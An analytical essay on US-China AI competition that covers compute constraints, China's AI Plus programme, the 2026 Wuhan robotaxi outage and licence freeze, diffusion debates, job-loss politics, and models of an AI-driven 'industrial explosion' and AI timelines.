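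If the trend continues, a company's research workforce will depend more and more on its chips. Imagine a Chinese lab with 1,000 researchers and an American lab with 500, using equally good AI models. The American lab has enough compute for its models to do the work of 7,000 more researchers. The Chinese lab has a seventh of that compute, so its models do the work of 1,000. In total, the Chinese lab has the labour of 2,000 researchers, about a quarter of the American lab's 7,500, even though it employs twice as many people.

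Efficient engineering like DeepSeek's would become more valuable in this situation, because a lab that halves the compute each AI researcher needs can run twice as many. This would help China a lot for a while, but American labs could adopt the same methods within months and would gain seven times as many extra AI researchers from them.

### Engineers who install AI

China's supply of engineers could stay valuable longer in factories, hospitals and power companies than in AI labs. An AI model can test a new training method overnight. An engineer who wants to change how a steel mill controls its furnace may have to wait weeks for a maintenance stop, fit new sensors, and convince the manager who is responsible if something goes wrong. Much of the knowledge needed, such as which machine drifts out of alignment when it gets hot, isn't written down.

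Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder, even though nearly all the work there happens on computers. Factories have more to check, and mistakes there can injure people. So as AI models produce more good ideas, companies may need more engineers who can safely put them into practice.

Open-weight models suit this work because companies can adapt them and run them on their own machines. Jin and colleagues find that versions modified by outside developers often match or beat the official release, and that the improvement is largest for small models, which need the least compute. They also find that Chinese developers kept adopting open models after growth among American developers levelled off.

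This advantage won't last forever. If an AI model can use a technician's phone camera to identify which valve to adjust, a company will need fewer experienced engineers. American companies will probably have the best such models first, but they will still need permission to stop a furnace.

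## The AI Plus programme and the robotaxi licence freeze: how far the state speeds up adoption

Engineers can install AI in a steel mill only if its managers want it, and the Chinese government is trying to make them want it. In August 2025 it launched AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through nearly every part of the economy. Eight months later it reportedly stopped issuing new permits for driverless taxis nationwide. AI Plus supports the idea that state direction will help China get more out of its smaller stock of chips, but the permit freeze is a reason to doubt it.

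### What AI Plus asks for

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, wants AI used in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The AI Plus programme continues a strategy Beijing first set out in 2017, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*.

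The State Council did not define the penetration rate, so officials can choose whichever definition makes the result look good. Its examples of smart devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables. If the rate is the share of people who own at least one of these, China could pass 70% just because people replace their phones every few years, but if it is the share of companies where AI agents do regular work, reaching 70% by 2027 would be an extraordinary achievement.

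Some of the follow-up plans are easier to check. The plan for manufacturing, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". But officials could meet that target by picking companies that already use AI well. MERICS reports that Beijing also aims to double the number of robots per manufacturing worker by 2030. Doubling the revised 2024 figure of 166 robots per 10,000 workers would give about 330, slightly more than the United States has now. China would need another two million robots. Six years of installations at the 2025 rate would supply them if few wore out, so meeting the target would require little more than the current pace.

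The 15th Five-Year Plan, which also sets the power targets, puts AI-controlled robots among its top new industries. Thousands of regional and industry plans must now follow it, according to IFR. The planners expect humanoid robots to become a commercial product only towards the end of the decade.

### How Beijing gets others to act

The State Council leaves most of the work to ministries, which write plans for their industries, and to provinces and cities, which write their own. Local officials' promotion depends partly on meeting the goals in such plans, so they look for projects they can report. The State Council also wants governments to buy AI products and rules that tolerate failed trials. Such rules matter in state-owned companies, because a manager at a power company has more to lose from a blackout than to gain from a better forecasting model. State companies run the grid, the largest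 banks and the phone networks, so an order to try AI can reach much of the economy quickly.

The funding clause gives no figure, but other programmes do. According to MERICS, a national venture fund and three regional ones will invest 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, or about $7 billion a year, in robotics and other new technologies. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) reports that private investors put $7.8 billion into Chinese AI in 2023 and $67.2 billion into American AI. If a full year of the state money had gone to AI in 2023, China's total would have almost doubled but still been less than a quarter of America's. The US also spends public money, but the CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in incentives for chip factories, not for companies that want to use AI.

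Local subsidies probably do more for adoption. Some provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects. If an inspection system costs a factory 1 million yuan and saves it 250,000 yuan a year, it pays for itself in four years without a subsidy and in under three with a 30% subsidy. But the subsidy also lowers the price of systems that save nothing, and officials can report those purchases too.

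### Solar panels, electric cars and a chip factory in Wuhan

China has used these methods before, with very different results. Cheap loans and competition between local governments helped build a solar industry that now makes more than 80% of the world's panels. Many solar companies failed, and the main subsidiary of Suntech, once the world's largest panel maker, went bankrupt in 2013. Beijing also subsidised electric car buyers for more than a decade. Many weak carmakers disappeared, and the survivors now export all over the world.

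State money has bought much less in chips than in solar. Wuhan Hongxin planned to spend 128 billion yuan on an advanced chip factory in Wuhan. A district government backed it even though its founders had little experience of making chips, and the company collapsed in 2021 without reaching commercial production. Other state-backed chipmakers did better, and SMIC now makes processors for Huawei.

AI adoption falls somewhere between solar manufacturing and advanced chipmaking in how easily the state can speed it up. Solar companies could buy their machines abroad, and anyone could test a panel by measuring its power output. Advanced chips need machines that very few companies can make, and district officials could not tell a good plan from a hopeless one. Good AI software is easy to get, but its value is hard to measure. Within a week, an official can count the hospitals that have installed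 a diagnostic assistant, but finding out whether doctors use it and whether their patients do any better may take years. The idle data centres in western China were an early example of what happens when local governments build before finding customers.

### Who uses AI more

Qian and Liu cite the most quoted comparison, in which 83% of Chinese companies regularly used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. But only 19% of Chinese companies had rebuilt whole processes around it, compared with 24% of American ones. If all the companies that had rebuilt processes were also regular users, they made up 23% of regular users in China and 37% in the United States.

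These numbers are old and not very reliable. The same paper cites a Chinese adoption rate of 15% for 2023. Adoption grew quickly after that, but a rise from 15% to 83% in at most two years suggests that the surveys covered different kinds of companies. Figures for individuals are no better. China had 230 million users of generative AI in June 2024, about 16% of its population, while around 28% of American employees had used it at work. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the American one covers only people with jobs.

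Qian and Liu also built a simulation in which China could catch up with the United States or partly overtake it. They assume that AI's usefulness follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the technology matures. China's curve is steeper, partly because of the 83% and 65% figures, but the American curve starts its rapid rise two years earlier. With the growth rates they chose, 0.38 for China and 0.30 for the United States, the curves cross in about 2032, when both countries are about 95% of the way to maturity. So even with faster adoption in China, the simulation puts the United States ahead for most of the period when AI improves the most. The simulation also leaves out the supply of chips.

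More recent evidence comes from company accounts. *百度Q3财报* (Yang, 2026) covers the third-quarter 2026 results of Baidu, which runs a large cloud business. Compared with a year earlier, Baidu reported that its revenue from renting out AI chips almost tripled, and outside customers spent almost 13 times as much on tokens from its model platform. Baidu says companies in 25 of China's 41 industrial categories use one of its AI products. Token spending probably started from a low base, and an industry counts if it has even one customer. Still, paying customers are better evidence of real use than survey answers, and by that measure American AI companies remain far ahead.

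### Jeffrey Ding's argument about diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known argument that adoption matters more than invention. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* discusses what economists call "general-purpose" technologies, which can improve work in many industries, as electricity did. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely benefits most, even if another country leads in inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany was strong in chemistry and other new sciences, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools into many factories.

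Ding thinks China is bad at diffusion, a problem he calls a "diffusion deficit". In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has giant cloud companies such as Alibaba. He also finds that the Chinese military lags well behind the American one in sharing technology and facilities with industry. He therefore rejects Anthropic's assumption that China would win on adoption if its models were equally good.

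Ding also expects adoption to take a long time. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies gradually, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and much less through new weapons. As a modern example, he cites an OpenAI team of three engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising it. A hospital or an army would have to make far larger changes.

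Since Ding first described China's deficit, Beijing has made diffusion a national goal, and strong Chinese open-weight models have let companies use AI without buying cloud services. Workers can also start using a chatbot without rebuilding the office, whereas factory owners had to rearrange their machines to get the most out of electric motors. In software, at least, AI is spreading much faster than electricity did, though adoption is easiest at AI companies such as Anthropic.

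Low cloud use still holds back more ambitious AI projects. An AI agent can't plan a factory's maintenance if the repair records are on paper or in five programs that don't share data. The deficit has probably narrowed much more for simple uses of AI than for ambitious ones, which would fit the older survey figures.

Ding's slow timetable also helps the case for China, because if AI takes ten years or more to change national power, China has time to build its own chip industry. But if AI improves as quickly as Anthropic expects, a decade of gradual adoption would take too long. Ding concedes that self-improving systems could make AI different from earlier technologies, though he gives that possibility little weight, and it deserves more after the progress of 2026.

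### Chatbots for everyone, agents for a few

Spreading AI widely takes chips as well as good policy. China has roughly a seventh of America's compute and almost five times as many workers, so it has about one thirty-fifth as much compute per worker. Some of that compute also has to go to training.

How much this matters depends on what people do with AI. Qian and Liu put China's workforce at about 770 million. Suppose 70% of them used a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, and that each Ascend chip ran around the clock at 1,943 tokens per second, the rate in Huawei's own test.

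| Use per worker per day | Tokens for all users per day | Ascend chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 short chatbot answers (10,000 tokens) | 5.4 trillion | 32,000 |
| An agent that works through long tasks (1 million tokens) | 540 trillion | 3.2 million |

Huawei could make the chips for the first case in about a week. The second case would take more than two years of its output at the 2026 rate, leaving no chips for training. The number of chips needed could be lower, because many of an agent's tokens are text it reads, which takes less computation than writing. It could also be higher, because most people work during the day, so the chips would be partly idle at night.

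China can therefore reach a high adoption rate without many chips if most people use AI lightly. The shortage would mainly limit how much work each user can hand over to AI, and the AI Plus targets don't measure that. To address the shortage, the State Council wants more efficient models and better Chinese chips, in addition to the planned network for sharing spare capacity. Only better chips would remove the limit, and they will take the longest.

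Some Chinese figures show no shortage of computing power. Qian and Liu quote a report by a government research academy that gives China 39% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 31%. Epoch AI's chip counts give China 10% and the United States 72%. The academy's figure probably includes a lot of weak hardware that is of little use for running large models.

### The Wuhan failure and the freeze

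A robotaxi does most of its computing on board, so the number of cars on the road depends more on permits, money and factories than on data centres. China is strong in car manufacturing and the state controls the permits, which should make robotaxis an ideal case for rapid adoption.

On the night of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. According to Kim (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, passengers waited inside for a long time, the emergency call function failed in some cars, and other vehicles reportedly rear-ended stopped robotaxis. Local police said a system fault was the likely cause.

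In April, three government agencies called in officials from every city with robotaxi services or trials and told them to review safety. Beijing also stopped issuing new licences, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Star, 2026). Companies could not add cars, start trials or enter new cities. Baidu had to suspend its service in Wuhan, but other services kept running. The ministries did not comment, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, according to *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* (The Standard).

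The freeze was short. Regulators finished their review in late June and gradually began to issue permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By early July, Wuhan residents were posting videos of Apollo Go cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers. Shenzhen, one of China's richest cities, was preparing for the industry to expand even during the central government's freeze. It loosened its law on driverless vehicles on 25 May, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026).

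By late July neither Baidu nor the government had explained publicly what went wrong. Regulators may have shared the details with other companies in private. If they didn't, Baidu's competitors could have the same fault in their own systems.

American regulators also restrict robotaxis. In November 2026 a California regulator barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from the state's freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides throughout the country, according to CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026). Beijing's response was much blunter than California's because it stopped a whole industry from expanding after one company's failure, though it also made every operator check its cars.

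### Robotaxi fleets after the freeze

| Operator | Fleet | Date | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony AI (China) | 2,768 | 30 September 2026 | 3,500 by the end of 2026 |
| WeRide (China) | over 1,800 | 31 July 2026 | not given |
| Apollo Go (China) | about 1,500 (estimate) | third quarter of 2026 | not given |
| Waymo (US) | about 4,000 | October 2026 | 20,000 by the end of 2027 |

The estimate for Apollo Go is based on the distance its cars drove, which was about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, or 370,000 a day. If each car covered 250 kilometres a day, there were about 1,500 of them. In April, Bloomberg reported that Apollo Go had only "hundreds of vehicles" in more than a dozen cities, and by October it was in 30 cities, some of them abroad. The other Chinese figures come from Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) and Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026). WeRide also makes driverless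 buses and vans, so its count may include vehicles that aren't taxis.

The three Chinese companies together have roughly 6,000 vehicles, about 50% more than Waymo. There are no equally good totals from before the freeze, but the freeze clearly didn't stop the industry growing. Pony AI's robotaxi revenue in the third quarter was 165% higher than a year earlier. The company has added newly licensed cars in Shanghai and started deploying in Hangzhou and Chongqing.

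Waymo may soon be ahead. DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo will use part of $5 billion in new debt to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. Pony AI lost $69 million from operations in the third quarter, so $5 billion would cover its losses at that rate for 18 years. According to Huxiu, each of Pony AI's newest cars now earns more than it costs to run in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but those earnings don't yet cover research or expansion into new cities. Private American capital can therefore fund years of losses to build up an industry, as people expect the Chinese state to do.

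Waymo's plan is ambitious, though. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company also wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. Reaching that target would have meant adding nearly 400 a week from the date of the report. Some of its new vehicles are vans from Zeekr, a Chinese carmaker. More cars don't always mean more useful work. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed a record 1.53 million rides in California in September, but drives nearly half its distance there without a passenger.

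### Jobs and the fear of unrest

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues in The Korea Times that because China has a thin safety net, workers who lose their jobs to AI have a lot to fear, and so does a government that depends on public calm. He says this weakness is missing from the usual argument for China's advantage, which is that an authoritarian government can ignore people who object. It doesn't have to win elections, independent unions can't organise strikes, and a city like Shenzhen can rewrite its traffic law without years of lawsuits.

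Public social spending in China is only about 10% of GDP, less than half the average among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and few unemployed people receive benefits. Frey contrasts this with England during the Industrial Revolution, where parishes had to support the poor by law. Counties that spent more on relief had fewer riots as industry grew. They may have been calmer for other reasons, but it is plausible that people resist machines less when losing their jobs wouldn't leave them destitute.

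Frey counts the 2026 licence freeze as evidence of this caution, but it is weak evidence because the freeze followed a dangerous technical failure and regulators resumed permits soon after a safety review. An earlier freeze supports him better. In 2024 Wuhan residents protested against Apollo Go because they feared taxi drivers would lose their jobs. Regulators stopped approvals late that year to calm the public and resumed them in early 2025, so protest did slow the state down, but only by months.

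Limits on layoffs could slow AI adoption more than the freeze on robotaxi licences. According to Frey, a Chinese court ruled in late April 2026 that an AI company couldn't legally dismiss an employee just because it had automated his role. State media have also criticised companies for considering AI layoffs, arguing that employers have a duty to protect their staff. But one ruling doesn't settle the law nationwide, and it doesn't stop companies from leaving jobs empty when people quit.

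That would still slow adoption. A call centre with 1,000 employees, for example, might be able to hand 30% of its work to AI. If the company can't dismiss anyone and 15% of the staff leave each year, it needs about two years to shrink by 300 people. Until then it pays for both the AI and the employees. That delay would matter more to the company than using a model that is six months behind. A growing company could avoid most of the cost by moving its staff to other work.

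Europe has a similar problem, and cutting jobs costs more there. Frey notes that the German software company SAP set aside €2.2 billion when it cut about 8,000 positions in 2024, or €275,000 each. American companies can usually dismiss people for much less. But unemployment insurance reaches a shrinking share of jobless Americans, so Frey thinks the United States could also face a backlash, and American voters have more ways than Chinese voters to get laws passed in response.

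Beijing is unlikely to fix the weak safety net that makes it cautious about AI adoption. MERICS sees signs in the 15th Five-Year Plan that officials are paying more attention to jobs lost to AI, but it doesn't expect Xi Jinping's government to build a welfare state. Nearly 300 million migrant workers have little protection, and youth unemployment is about 17%.

The government will probably push AI hardest where workers are scarce. AI Plus directs AI agents towards dangerous work and jobs that employers can't fill. Using robots in factories with an ageing workforce is politically easy, but automating offices is harder because unemployed graduates hope to find work there. Today's AI models are much better at office work than at physical tasks such as threading a cable, so the government has the most reason to hold back in the jobs where AI could already help the most.

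## Could a country behind in AI lead in robot-built industry?

If AI learned to do physical work as well as office work, robots guided by it could do everything factory workers do, including building more robots, and industry could grow many times faster than it ever has. This may be the most favourable scenario for China, because it could develop such AI later than other countries and still have the most factories to use it in.

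Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call this kind of growth an "industrial explosion". They work at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, and describe their paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, as a rough research note. They expect an "intelligence explosion" to come first, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model almost at once, but making millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

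### From better-run factories to robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone, so an AI model could watch each task and suggest a better way to do it. The model could also find improvements for the whole factory and coordinate large projects.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A large set of factories and machines could together make every machine in the set, though no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines far too small to see build things almost atom by atom. It is the most speculative of the three, and the contest between countries would probably be settled before this stage began.

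Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a company are up to twice as productive as average, the best-run companies are about three times as productive as average, and people who lose office jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to ten.

A tenfold gain is probably too high for heavy industry. Good advice can't make a furnace melt steel much faster than its heating allows, and ten times the output needs nearly ten times the materials. But even a much smaller gain would be worth a lot to China, which has about 122 million manufacturing workers. The United States has about 13 million, an estimate based on its robot stock and robot density.

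China would need chips to direct all these people. Suppose an AI model the size of DeepSeek-R1 gave each worker ten tokens of advice per second. At the speed Huawei measured in its own test, that would take about 630,000 Ascend chips, or five months of Huawei's output. Interpreting the video from the workers' cameras would take more chips. China could manage this over a few years, but the United States, with better models and more chips, would get there first. Until China caught up, a tenfold gain would put American factories well ahead of Chinese ones. China could make the same gain later, but the United States would keep whatever it had built by then.

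### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of factory robots took about six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, the first doubling would take about a year.

One way to estimate how quickly factories could reproduce themselves is to compare the value of what they produce each year with the value of their buildings and machines. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If all that output had been new factories and machines, replacing the existing ones would have taken about two years. That estimate is too optimistic because human labour accounts for about half of the cost, but automated factories could shorten the time by running day and night. Davidson and Hadshar think better management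 by AI could then cut it by a factor of two to four.

The other estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three shifts and is twice as productive as an average worker would do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The estimate rises to between one and two years because the robots would also have to build their own factories, and building them quickly is expensive. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about a year.

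Today's humanoids are far from this, since even one that ran around the clock in a Chinese factory would take more than three years to pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar also give a longer estimate, "a few years", at the end of their more detailed discussion. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

A different method supports the estimate of about one year. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. The paper treats robots and chips as products that industry could make like any others, and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it put all its output into expansion. Physical output would double in about a year, or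 in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Making the robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changes the result.

The calculation uses production methods from 2017 and assumes no new technology, which is cautious, but it also assumes that robots can do every necessary job. Grilo (2026) objects in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

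The first few years would also be slower, because the world has few suitable robots and the machine tools needed to build them are scarce. Binder estimates that if AGI arrived today, electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

China has an advantage in expanding its electricity supply. Doubling electricity output in four years requires growth of 19% a year. The power plants China built in 2025 could raise its output by about 10%, so it is building at about half the necessary pace. The United States added about 4% to its capacity in 2024.

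### Why growth would speed up

If robots never became easier to make, their number would keep taking the same time to double. But manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they produce more. Once a robot takes half as much work to build, the same number of robots can build twice as many new ones in a year, so the growth rate doubles.

How quickly costs fall as production grows depends on the industry. For the economy as a whole, production has to double about 3 times before costs halve. In computer hardware it takes 1 to 2.5 doublings, and in energy 2 to 10. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates 1 doubling for robots, but has not published its data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on 1 to 5.

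If the time it takes for the number of robots to double halved after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the next three only three months each. After a little more than five years, there would be 512 times as many robots. Growth would speed up much sooner if the doubling time halved after every doubling, and much later if it halved after every five.

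Physical limits would eventually stop this. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Using these animals as a rough guide to the fastest possible growth, Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots and factories might one day double in days or weeks. They also calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, if the robots used no more energy than people. Long before growth reaches such limits, some other kind of equipment might prove harder to make cheaply and slow production of the rest.

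### Why an authoritarian state might win this race

In Forethought's January 2026 podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discussed why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. They also asked whether such a government could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

The power to hold down consumption is one possible advantage, because it leaves more output to reinvest. In Binder's calculation, an economy that reinvests everything doubles in about 12 months, while one that reinvests half its output takes 20. If China reinvested everything and the United States reinvested half, China's industry would grow 32-fold in five years and America's eightfold. Even if China started two years later, from the same industrial base the United States had started with, it would catch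 up about three years after it began.

China already makes more goods than it consumes. Its government can override much local opposition to new factories, though fear of unrest could slow it down.

In practice the difference in reinvestment would probably be smaller. Binder expects countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of their output, because they would otherwise fall behind their competitors. American investors already accept years of losses in AI and robotaxis, so they would be unlikely to need a government order to invest in a factory that could copy itself in a year.

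### How late China could afford to be

Suppose the United States begins its industrial explosion first, and its stock of robots and factories doubles every T years. China has R times as much to begin with but starts L years later. By then the American stock has grown by a factor of 2^(L/T). China is still ahead if that factor is smaller than R, which means:

L < T × log2(R)

The logarithm is the number of doublings it takes to grow R-fold. If both countries grow at the same rate after China starts, whichever is ahead at that point will stay ahead.

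China has about five times as many factory robots as the United States, a lead of 2.3 doublings. If robot numbers doubled every year, China could start that growth up to 2.3 years after the United States and stay ahead. If they doubled every month, it could start only about ten weeks later. China's manufacturing output by value is roughly 1.7 to 2 times the American level, so by that measure the delay would have to be much shorter.

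Davidson uses a different curve for growth that speeds up, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025):

Y = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y is output, Y0 is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that sets the speed of growth. When kY0t reaches 1, the formula gives infinite output. No economy can produce infinite output, so this point is better read as the time when growth speeds up sharply until physical limits stop it.

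A country that starts with R times the output reaches runaway growth in 1/R of the time. If the United States needs τ years, China needs τ/R years plus its delay of L. China therefore gets there first only if:

L < (1 − 1/R) × τ

On this curve the first doubling takes half of τ. If America's first doubling takes a year, then τ is two years.

| China's starting lead | Longest delay if stocks double every year | If they double every month | If growth speeds up after a first doubling of one year |
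|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (factory robots) | 2.3 years | 10 weeks | 1.6 years |
| 2 times (manufacturing, upper figure) | 1 year | 4 weeks | 1 year |
| 1.7 times (manufacturing, lower figure) | 9 months | 3 weeks | 10 months |

Under both formulas, China has to start before American industry has grown R-fold. Chinese AI models are currently three to eight months behind. If that were also the delay in starting an industrial explosion, China would stay ahead in every case with a one-year doubling time, though only just in the bottom row. If the lag grew to between 12 and 24 months, as Anthropic says it could, China's lead in robots might still be enough, but its lead in manufacturing would not be.

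Neither measure is ideal. Robot counts leave out the machine tools, motors, metals and electricity that a country also needs, in the right proportions, to build more robots. Manufacturing value added covers more of these, but it understates how much China physically makes. China probably leads by a factor of two to five in the equipment that matters, which would make up for a delay of one to 2.3 years if the equipment doubled every year.

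A late start would also hurt China far more if growth sped up as in Davidson's curve than if industry doubled steadily every year. Suppose China starts a year after the United States, but with 1.7 times the industry the United States started with. Under either formula, the United States is 18% ahead when China starts. With steady doubling, the lead stays at 18%. With Davidson's curve, it grows in a little over 11 months until the United States has about 4.5 times as much industry as China.

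### Unequal technology, allied factories and chips

These formulas assume that both countries use equally good technology, that they don't trade, and that China's industry doesn't grow before its explosion begins. The last assumption is slightly unfair to China. Its robot stock grew by about 13% in 2025, and each further year of such growth would let it start about two months later.

The assumption of equal technology matters more. AI runs the factories in these scenarios, so better AI could make them grow faster. Suppose American industry doubles every nine months and Chinese industry every 12, and China starts a year later with five times as much industry as the United States started with. Chinese industry is then twice as large as American industry, but the United States overtakes it about three years later. A lasting difference in growth rates therefore matters more than any lead in existing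 robots. China would need its AI to catch up before faster American growth erased its lead.

The United States could also use its allies' factories. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together had about three-quarters as many robots as China in 2024. With a doubling time of one year, that would reduce the delay China could have without losing its lead to about five months. By manufacturing value added, the United States and its main allies are ahead of China, so China would be behind even without a delay. Both comparisons assume that the allies act together.

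Robots also need chips. If China built ten million robots a year with one AI chip in each, it would need almost seven times as many chips as Huawei is expected to make in 2026. These could be simpler than data-centre chips, but China would still have to make millions of them. It would also need data-centre chips to design factories and plan their work. Fedasiuk, whose report *Voltcraft* is about industrial competition in the age of AI, thinks compute will be central to that competition, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*.

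The shortage would be less serious if an industrial explosion included chipmaking, since robots could help build chip factories. But much of what China lacks is knowledge of how to make the most advanced chipmaking machines. More robots would give Chinese engineers more equipment to experiment with, but the engineers would still have to work out how to solve problems that ASML has already solved.

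### Trading blocs and copying

On Davidson's curve, a larger economy grows faster, so whoever starts with more has an advantage. Countries that trade freely can share their gains, so Davidson argues that the relevant unit is a trading bloc rather than a country. A bloc with more than half of world output could cut off the rest of the world and eventually outgrow it.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it could not do this alone at first. Forethought suggests that a lead in AI could raise its share to about 70% if it gained as much as Britain did in the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. China could also reach that position if it led in AI, especially if developing the most advanced systems required a huge industrial build-out.

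Cutting off trade would hurt every country, because none makes everything it needs. Davidson gives the example of a sudden break that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. China would lose access to foreign chipmaking machines, and American companies would lose access to Chinese magnets. A bloc whose output was about to start doubling every year might still accept a short loss in return for lasting dominance, or it might separate from its rivals gradually to avoid most of the damage.

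Forethought thinks the strongest objection to the idea that a leader would pull away is that others could copy the leader's technology. They can study what the leader had to invent. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model gave other developers useful hints about how to reproduce it. Robots would be harder to protect than AI models, because a buyer can take one apart.

Another reason the leader's factories might not dominate is that AI models would be most valuable where there are workers and machines for them to direct, and most of those are outside the United States. American companies would want to sell their AI to German factories, for example, and the new robots would then be built in Germany. Each generation of robots would build the next one in the same place. If several American companies competed to sell the AI, the factory owners might keep most of the profits.

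This would help China enormously if Washington allowed the trade, because China has more factories than any other country. Washington probably wouldn't allow it, given its new limits on renting chips, in which case allied factories would get much of the benefit instead. Chinese companies would then have to rely on their own models or on stolen ones. Stolen models would shorten the delay, but China would still need enough chips to run them.

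Copying has helped poorer countries catch up for decades, but it may become less effective. In a March 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast*, Stanford economist Phil Trammell discusses why catch-up growth could end after full automation and whether autocracies could outgrow democracies. RAND, an American research organisation, uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself instead of fading. A lead of a year or two is much more likely to fade if rivals can copy quickly.

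If China pulled ahead in industry on Earth, the United States might also be able to compensate by dominating space. Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss this possibility in Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026). SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use. But a country needs a large industrial base on Earth to make satellites, and a rival could attack launch sites or jam signals.

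### If decisive AI comes in 2027 or 2028

The AI Futures Project expects China to be in a strong position if the fastest AI progress comes in the 2030s. But if AI begins to improve itself rapidly in 2027 or 2028, the group thinks compute will decide the outcome, because China won't be able to make enough advanced chips by then and the United States will have enough electricity. It also thinks the United States could keep a strong lead until 2035 or later if export controls are strictly enforced. Weak enforcement would leave it with a slight lead in 2027 that fell to almost nothing by 2030.

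Since then the group's forecasts have moved in both directions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. They later revised this to about 75%. By April the group expected AI to arrive sooner, and Kokotajlo had moved his middle estimate for AI that could replace all human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026).

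The biggest change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect that an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029.

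Their main evidence was an 11-week study in which METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, which implies that AI alone made scores rise about 1.7 times as fast (1 plus 80% of 0.9).

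That is strong evidence that progress has sped up, but weaker evidence of how much of the speedup AI caused. METR's estimate falls as low as 1.1 times under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. The 80% figure is a guess. METR believes extra training compute could not explain the change, but it removed the supporting details from the public version. Most of the tests also have clear goals and easily checked answers, which very little factory work has.

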